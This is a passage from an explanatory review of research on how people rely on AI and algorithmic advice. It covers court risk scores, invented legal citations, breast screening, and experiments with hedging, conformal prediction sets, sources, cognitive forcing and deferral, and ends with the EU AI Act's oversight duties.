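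Imai, Jiang and colleagues reported in 2023 on a randomised trial of a different score, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. A judge deciding on release before trial received it in some cases, chosen at random, and decided without it in the others. The assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions overall, or on what defendants did afterwards.

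Ben-Michael and colleagues later analysed the trial and found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following its recommendations mechanically would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. On that evidence, the judge was right to give it little weight. The finding is also a reason for caution about simulations such as the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm produced large reductions in crime or jailing in New York. Their algorithm was more elaborate than the Wisconsin assessment, but nobody had tested it with judges.

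### Lawyers and invented citations

Some lawyers submit citations that a chatbot has made up, even though they have a strong reason to check their briefs and checking whether a case exists takes a minute. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged.

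The total has risen quickly. In a mailing list post, Derek Jones (2025) counted 212 cases on 16 July 2025, and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 on 4 June 2026. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database grew by about four cases a day between the first two counts and five a day between the last two.

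We can't calculate from this how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings involved a chatbot. If there were 100,000, then 2,184 cases would be about 2% of them, but if there were 10 million, it would be about 0.02%. The count is also incomplete, since it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that courts dealt with silently.

For the same reason, the growth could mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use chatbots, or that judges and opposing lawyers have learnt to check citations. The American share of 68% also doesn't show that American lawyers check less. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings, ideally including some from before chatbots existed.

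The cases show that training, professional duty and the threat of a penalty don't always make people perform a simple check. Courts have begun to require it explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule in one American state under which filers must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a case is accurately cited takes longer than checking that it exists, because someone has to read it.

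### What people say about checking, and what they do

Most of the evidence on everyday use comes from surveys. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of it.

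People can have little trust in a system and still use its output without checking it, as Lee and See's account of reliance would predict. The 66% is easy to over-interpret because it includes both people who skipped the check once, on an email, and people who never check anything. People may also forget the times they didn't check, or prefer not to admit them.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the web browsing of 900 adults who had agreed to share it for March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. In a Pew survey that August, about half of the Americans who had seen such summaries said they had at least some trust in them, but only 6% said they had a lot.

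Few people express great trust in the summaries, but readers follow a link to the sources only once in a hundred visits. This doesn't prove that they believe what they read, because someone who wants to know an actor's age may not care enough to check, and the searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't. But readers who open the sources so rarely can't be catching many errors that way.

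Chatbot records show mainly what people ask for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated tools to classify a large sample of messages from the product's users. About half of the messages asked for information or advice, and this use was growing faster than requests to produce something, such as a letter or code. The records don't show whether a user then phones a doctor or looks the answer up elsewhere, so a company that wanted to measure reliance would have to ask users afterwards or follow what they did next.

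### Where machine advice helped

The clearest success is breast screening, and it differs from the less successful cases in three ways. The programme could measure how often the software was wrong, a fixed rule determined what happened at each score, and later diagnoses showed which cancers the procedure had missed. People who asked a chatbot about their symptoms had none of these. Several of the other studies complicate the conclusion that machine advice helps wherever all three are present.

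Knowing a model's error rate doesn't seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists the model's accuracy figures and 50 examples of its output, but the predictions still brought no average gain.

Fixed rules aren't always necessary either. In the German screening programme, radiologists could choose whether to use AI on an examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reported that radiologists detected about 18% more cancers when they used AI. They weren't randomly assigned to use it, so the comparison is weaker than the Swedish one, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. The software did have one fixed function, which was to alert radiologists when they were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. Because the alert came after their first judgement, it couldn't influence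 that judgement.

Feedback is the least tested of the three. Jones and colleagues showed in the laboratory that people quickly abandon a chatbot once they see it is wrong. In the hospitals with the blood-clot tool, radiologists changed their behaviour a good deal over two years, but the published results don't show whether they got better at rejecting its mistakes. In screening, an interval cancer may appear two years after the mammogram, far too late to teach the radiologist much about that image. The programme's managers can use such cancers to judge whether the procedure works, and they can change the rule. Judges get distorted feedback because they never learn what the people they jailed would have done if released.

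Breast screening is also an unusually favourable task. Radiologists answer the same narrow question about thousands of women, and a biopsy can resolve most doubtful cases. Perhaps any reasonable way of using good software would have worked there. Testing this would require giving the same tool to similar professionals with and without a fixed rule, which none of these studies did.

A fixed rule can also do harm when the score predicts the wrong thing. The health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited had automatic thresholds, and records of later costs would have confirmed its forecasts every year. The programme had something close to all three features, but it still left out sicker Black patients because the outcome it could check was cost, whereas the outcome in the Swedish trial was cancer itself.

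## Tests of methods for matching reliance to accuracy

In the Swedish screening trial, the machine's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Most people who use machine advice have no such rule and must judge each answer for themselves. Researchers have tried to help by changing what people see, making them think or check before they accept an answer, and dividing cases between people and machines.

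Many experiments use advice that is wrong half the time, which can make methods that increase caution look better than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose a warning makes people reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 10 more of every 100 right ones. If 50 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, people will reject 10 more wrong answers and 5 more right ones. If only 10 are wrong, they will reject 2 more wrong answers and 9 more right ones.

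### Phrases and numbers that state confidence

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hedging phrases reduce reliance on wrong answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of these answers were wrong. Some participants saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half the answers. Others saw an impersonal hedge instead, such as "It's not clear, but". All participants could also search the web.

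People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, but the improvement over unhedged answers could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right. They reported searching the web for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people who saw unhedged AI answers.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The table shows how often participants answered correctly with and without a hedge in the reply.

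| Hedge | AI was right: no hedge → hedge | AI was wrong: no hedge → hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects held elsewhere, hedging an answer would help only if its chance of being wrong exceeded 3.0/(3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%. For impersonal hedges the threshold is about 43%. Both figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would probably lower people's accuracy by hedging every answer, and would do better to hedge only the answers it is least sure of.

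First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that chooses between chatbot versions by how much users like them could therefore remove a feature that makes users more accurate.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the reported percentages are multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses. The gap between doubtful and confident phrases is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may well explain smaller gaps, such as the one between "pretty sure" (52%) and "fairly sure" (68%).

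A system can state its confidence more precisely as a percentage than in words. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people did better when they saw the system's confidence as a number. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect of stating confidence across the experiments they pooled.

### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions, so poor decisions may not be due only to people using percentages badly. They assume that a doctor who would treat a patient at certain levels of her own and the machine's confidence would also do so if either level were higher.

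Suppose a doctor wants to treat patients whose risk of a lung disease exceeds 50%. A machine estimates that risk from the X-ray alone, while the doctor also knows the patient's history. An old, healed infection leaves a scar that raises the machine's estimate, and a record of the infection makes the doctor more suspicious. The patients with both a high estimate and a suspicious doctor therefore include many healthy people with scars.

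| | Machine's estimate is 40% | Machine's estimate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is less suspicious | 20 of 100 ill | 75 of 100 ill |
| Doctor is more suspicious | 60 of 100 ill | 45 of 100 ill |

The machine is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it gives a 40% chance of illness are ill, as are 120 of the 200 it gives 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since 105 of the 200 patients she suspects more strongly are ill, compared with 95 of the others. The best policy is to treat patients when either the machine's estimate or the doctor's suspicion is high, but not when both are. This means treating the groups with 75 and 60 ill patients, and it is right for 270 of the 400 patients. No sensible doctor would arrive at that rule from the two confidence levels, because it leaves patients untreated when both are high. The best she can do is treat every patient for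 whom at least one is high, which is right for 260 patients.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence "aligned" if the true risk never falls when the machine's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. They prove that some sensible policy is then optimal. If confidence is only approximately aligned, with violations of size α, the loss from using the best sensible policy is limited. It is at most 2.5α when a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so violations of 2 percentage points lead to at most 5 fewer right decisions per 100.

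One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the machine separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the machine would then report 20%, 75%, 60% and 45% for the four groups, and the doctor could treat everyone above 50%. But she must record her own opinion before the machine can give its estimate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared four tasks in which people had used a classifier's advice, and found that decisions tended to be better where confidence was better aligned. The four tasks could differ in many other ways, so this supports the theory only weakly.

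### Sets of possible answers

A system can show every plausible answer instead of one answer with a percentage. Conformal prediction is a method for building these sets of answers so that they contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

The designer first runs the model on n calibration cases with known answers. Each case gets a score, usually 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label, so a high score means the model did badly. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

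k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate the designer will accept. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For a new case, the set contains every label that scores no worse than the 90th-ranked score. If that score is 0.85, the set keeps every label with a probability of at least 15%. A scan for which the model gives three diseases 60%, 25% and 10% gets a set of two, and a scan with one disease at 97% gets a set of one.

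The method works because the new case resembles the calibration cases, so the score of its true label is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 existing scores. The set includes the true label in 90 of those positions, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The guarantee holds only on average. If the sets contain the right label for 95% of 900 easy cases and 45% of 100 hard ones, they succeed in 855 + 45 = 900 cases out of 1,000. This meets the 90% guarantee, but a user with a hard case has only a 45% chance of seeing the right label. Even the average can fall below 90% if a hospital starts to receive different patients.

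*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared giving people conformal sets with giving them the model's three most likely labels or no help. The researchers recruited 450 people, 50 for each condition on each of three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, named the emotion in an online comment, or said what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the right label about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

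| Task | Model's first choice was right | Average size of conformal set | Conformal sets containing the right label | Answers people chose from the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94% | 95% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 92% | 92% |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98% | 99% |

On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels. On the emotion task, for example, they got 59.1% right with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. They gained most when the set had a single label, which happened when the model was confident. The sets didn't consistently make people faster or slower.

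However, on the emotion and name tasks, the model's first choice was right more often than people with conformal sets were. No group in the trial saw that first choice with a confidence percentage, so the trial doesn't show that conformal sets are better than this simpler format.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that conformal sets may help people see when to trust them, because people chose from the set about as often as it contained the right label. But these rates can match even if people ignore the differences between cases. If the set lacks the right label in 8% of cases, and someone chooses a label outside it in a random 8%, the two will coincide in only about 0.6% of cases. The published averages don't separate over-reliance on sets that lacked the right label from under-reliance on sets that had it.

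In 2023, Straitouri and colleagues proposed a stricter use of conformal sets, in which the person must choose from the set and the designer searches for the error rate α that makes the person's answers most accurate. A smaller set rules out more of the person's mistakes, but also leaves out the right answer more often. In their later experiment, people who had to choose from the set did better than people who could choose outside it, so overriding the machine did more harm than good in that setting.

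Knowing how to use a set is harder when some mistakes are much worse than others. If a set for a headache contains "tension headache" and "bleeding around the brain", a doctor choosing whether to order a scan still needs to know how likely the bleeding is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that a calibrated probability determines the best decision for someone who knows how bad each mistake would be, while the best use of a conformal set is not fully defined.

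### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept a machine's answer, whether or not it was right. Designers often hope explanations will instead let users judge an answer on its merits.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with access to a chatbot's answers. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers varied whether the chatbot's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

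| The reply contained | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent when the answer was right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 32.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 / 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 26.6% | 68.2% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 20.1% | 76.9% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations reduced under-reliance by 11 points but raised over-reliance by about 5. Sources reduced both, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The sources also took time to use, particularly when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Some participants wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted the chatbot.

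People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones, probably because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. On those questions, the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible.

The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. At the rates in the table, people using a chatbot that is right half the time would get 52.6% of answers correct if it gave sources alone, and 51.5% if it gave sources and explanations. With a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Both are well below 90% because people reject so many right answers, though they would probably reject fewer from a chatbot with a good record.

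Participants opened at least one source for about 28% of the replies that had sources and no explanation. In Pew's records of ordinary Google searches, people opened the sources of AI summaries far less often. The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, whereas Fan and colleagues found that many of the works chatbots cite don't support the claims they are cited for. Several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. If few users open the links, sources may increase over-reliance instead of reducing it.

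A contradiction within the reply is easier to notice than one in a linked page. In three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, the chatbot contradicted itself. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were more often right when an explanation contained a contradiction. But the researchers had not planted the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so the difference may have come from the questions themselves.

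### Deciding before seeing the advice

People can also fail to use the information in front of them because thinking takes effort. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a system's advice. Depending on the design, participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the machine's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who enjoy thinking benefited more than others.

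A chatbot can also give its reasoning but leave the user to work out the final answer. *To rely or not to rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this and two other methods, a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain passages. The 400 participants answered logical reasoning questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw the chatbot's advice, then answered again. The three methods reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make reliance more appropriate, because people also rejected more good advice.

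Both results fit research that Raees and Papangelis describe, in which people seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Someone is more likely to check an email to their manager than the mood of a stranger's post. Making people think first raises the effort of accepting advice, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack. It should therefore work best on questions they could answer themselves, such as the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and help little with obscure facts.

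In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least some participants answered alone before they saw any advice. Researchers use this procedure to measure reliance, but it is also a form of cognitive forcing. People who ask a chatbot a question at home usually see its answer before forming their own, so these experiments may underestimate how much they over-rely on it.

### Tools for checking an answer

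A chatbot can also provide a button that checks its answer against evidence. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people, who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one prompt and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no such option.

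The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. People also found false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

People who choose to check may already have been more sceptical, so comparing them with people who don't check tends to exaggerate the effect of checking. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report results for it separately. Because every answer was false, the experiment couldn't show whether the tool would also make people doubt true answers.

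The experiment measured trust rather than reliance. Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) say in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* that research often confuses scepticism, verification and reliance. A user may doubt an answer, fail to check it and follow it anyway. A warning that increases doubt without leading users to check the answer may therefore leave their reliance on it unchanged.

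### Practice with feedback

Practising on questions with known answers could teach people when a system tends to fail. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants quickly stopped relying on a bad chatbot once they saw the correct answers. But recognising a system that is always wrong is much easier than learning which answers to doubt from a system that is usually right.

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, a user who practises on 20 cases will see two errors on average, and has a 12% chance of seeing none (0.9²⁰). If the errors are concentrated in one kind of case that makes up 5% of all cases, the user has a 36% chance of seeing no case of that kind (0.95²⁰). A trainer could choose practice cases that show more of the system's failures, but users might then conclude that it fails more often than it does and reject good advice, so the trainer would also have to tell them the true error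 rate.

Cresswell and colleagues gave every participant, with or without machine help, 20 practice cases and showed the right answer after each response. Because everyone got the same practice, the trial doesn't show how much the practice contributed. An experiment to settle this would give everyone the same advice, show the correct answers to only half the participants, and then test both groups on new cases without feedback. It would need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

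### Dividing cases between people and machines

All of these methods leave people to decide whether to accept the advice. Learning to defer is an alternative in which a program decides who handles each case. It estimates the probability m that the machine will be right and the probability h that the person will be. It gives the case to the person if

h > m + c

where c is the value of the person's time, measured in the same units as accuracy. The person then works without advice, so they can neither over-rely nor under-rely on it.

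Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. On 800 of them the machine is right 95% of the time and radiologists 90%. On the other 200 the machine is right 70% of the time and radiologists 85%. The machine alone would get 900 right and the radiologists alone 890. If the machine reads the 800 and radiologists read the 200, they will get 760 + 170 = 930 right, with radiologists doing a fifth of the reading. But the machine will be wrong on 40 of its 800 scans, which no radiologist will check.

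In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues applied this idea to existing breast-screening records from Britain. They estimated that a program that chose between the machine's reading and the clinicians' could cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduce clinicians' workload by 66%. They calculated this from past decisions, as Agarwal and colleagues did for chest X-rays. Radiologists who read only the difficult cases may behave differently from those who read everything. Their skills could also change, which would make the estimates of h out of date.

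Babbar and colleagues combined deferral with sets of answers in 2022 and tested the combination on people. But as Cresswell and colleagues point out, the experimenters hand-picked the images to highlight certain kinds of case, including ones where the model's first choice was wrong. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on a typical sample of cases.

### The overall record

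Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour. They found 22 studies and classed 7 as showing a positive effect on appropriate reliance, 5 a negative effect and 6 no explicit effect. The positive results came mostly from methods that make people think harder, such as cognitive forcing, or that offer a second opinion. Explanations based on examples or on features of the case had no effect, nor did showing the machine's uncertainty.

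The five negative results in Raees and Papangelis include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which the paper counts as "interventions". Neither is a plausible remedy, so the results don't mean that five methods failed. Counting studies also gives small experiments the same weight as large ones, and "no effect" may only mean that an experiment had too few participants to detect one.

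Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI system. In about half, the researchers acknowledged that the tasks had little to do with participants' expertise or interests. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a method would affect radiologists or judges, whose knowledge may make them better at recognising errors but also more willing to reject good advice.

### Whether reliance is the right target

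Every method so far needs cases with known right answers, at least to test whether it works. Benk and Sokol object that researchers have applied the aim of calibrated trust far beyond the industrial settings where it began, without checking whether it still makes sense. Many decisions have no settled right answer, and the machine's advice may change what the person wants. For example, a chatbot that reassures someone about a headache may make them less keen to have a scan, and so change the standard by which they would judge the advice.

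Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which a machine could help. It could recommend one of the available options, help someone choose a strategy for deciding, or help them work out their goals and alternatives. Following a recommendation is one of many strategies, which also include fixed rules, routines and small steps. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache might take a painkiller and see a doctor if the pain lasts two more days. If there are no danger signs, that plan is reasonable whether or not the chatbot has identified the cause, so the user depends less on its accuracy.

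This is a good argument against judging all machine advice by how often people follow it correctly. But even the plan for the headache depends on a factual judgement that there are no danger signs. Benk and Sokol accept that it is hard to judge decisions by how people made them, because a bad outcome makes even a careful decision look like a failure. They also do not propose an experiment to test whether helping people with strategies and goals leads to better decisions.

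### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires accuracy reporting for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems for hiring, credit scoring and the courts. Under Article 15, the provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used to assess it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give, where appropriate, the system's performance for the particular groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. These requirements would not usually apply to a general chatbot that answers a question about a headache.

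Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Kim and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, describe the article as requiring developers to create and evaluate ways to prevent over-reliance. The adopted text requires less, because a provider can make users aware of automation bias without showing that they rely on the system any less when it is wrong.

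These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Awareness alone may not achieve much. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had just completed a course on evaluating chatbots' output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their accuracy. Separate accuracy figures for groups of patients or types of case would be more useful than a single figure because they would show users where to check more carefully. The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, generally requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before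 anyone acts on it.
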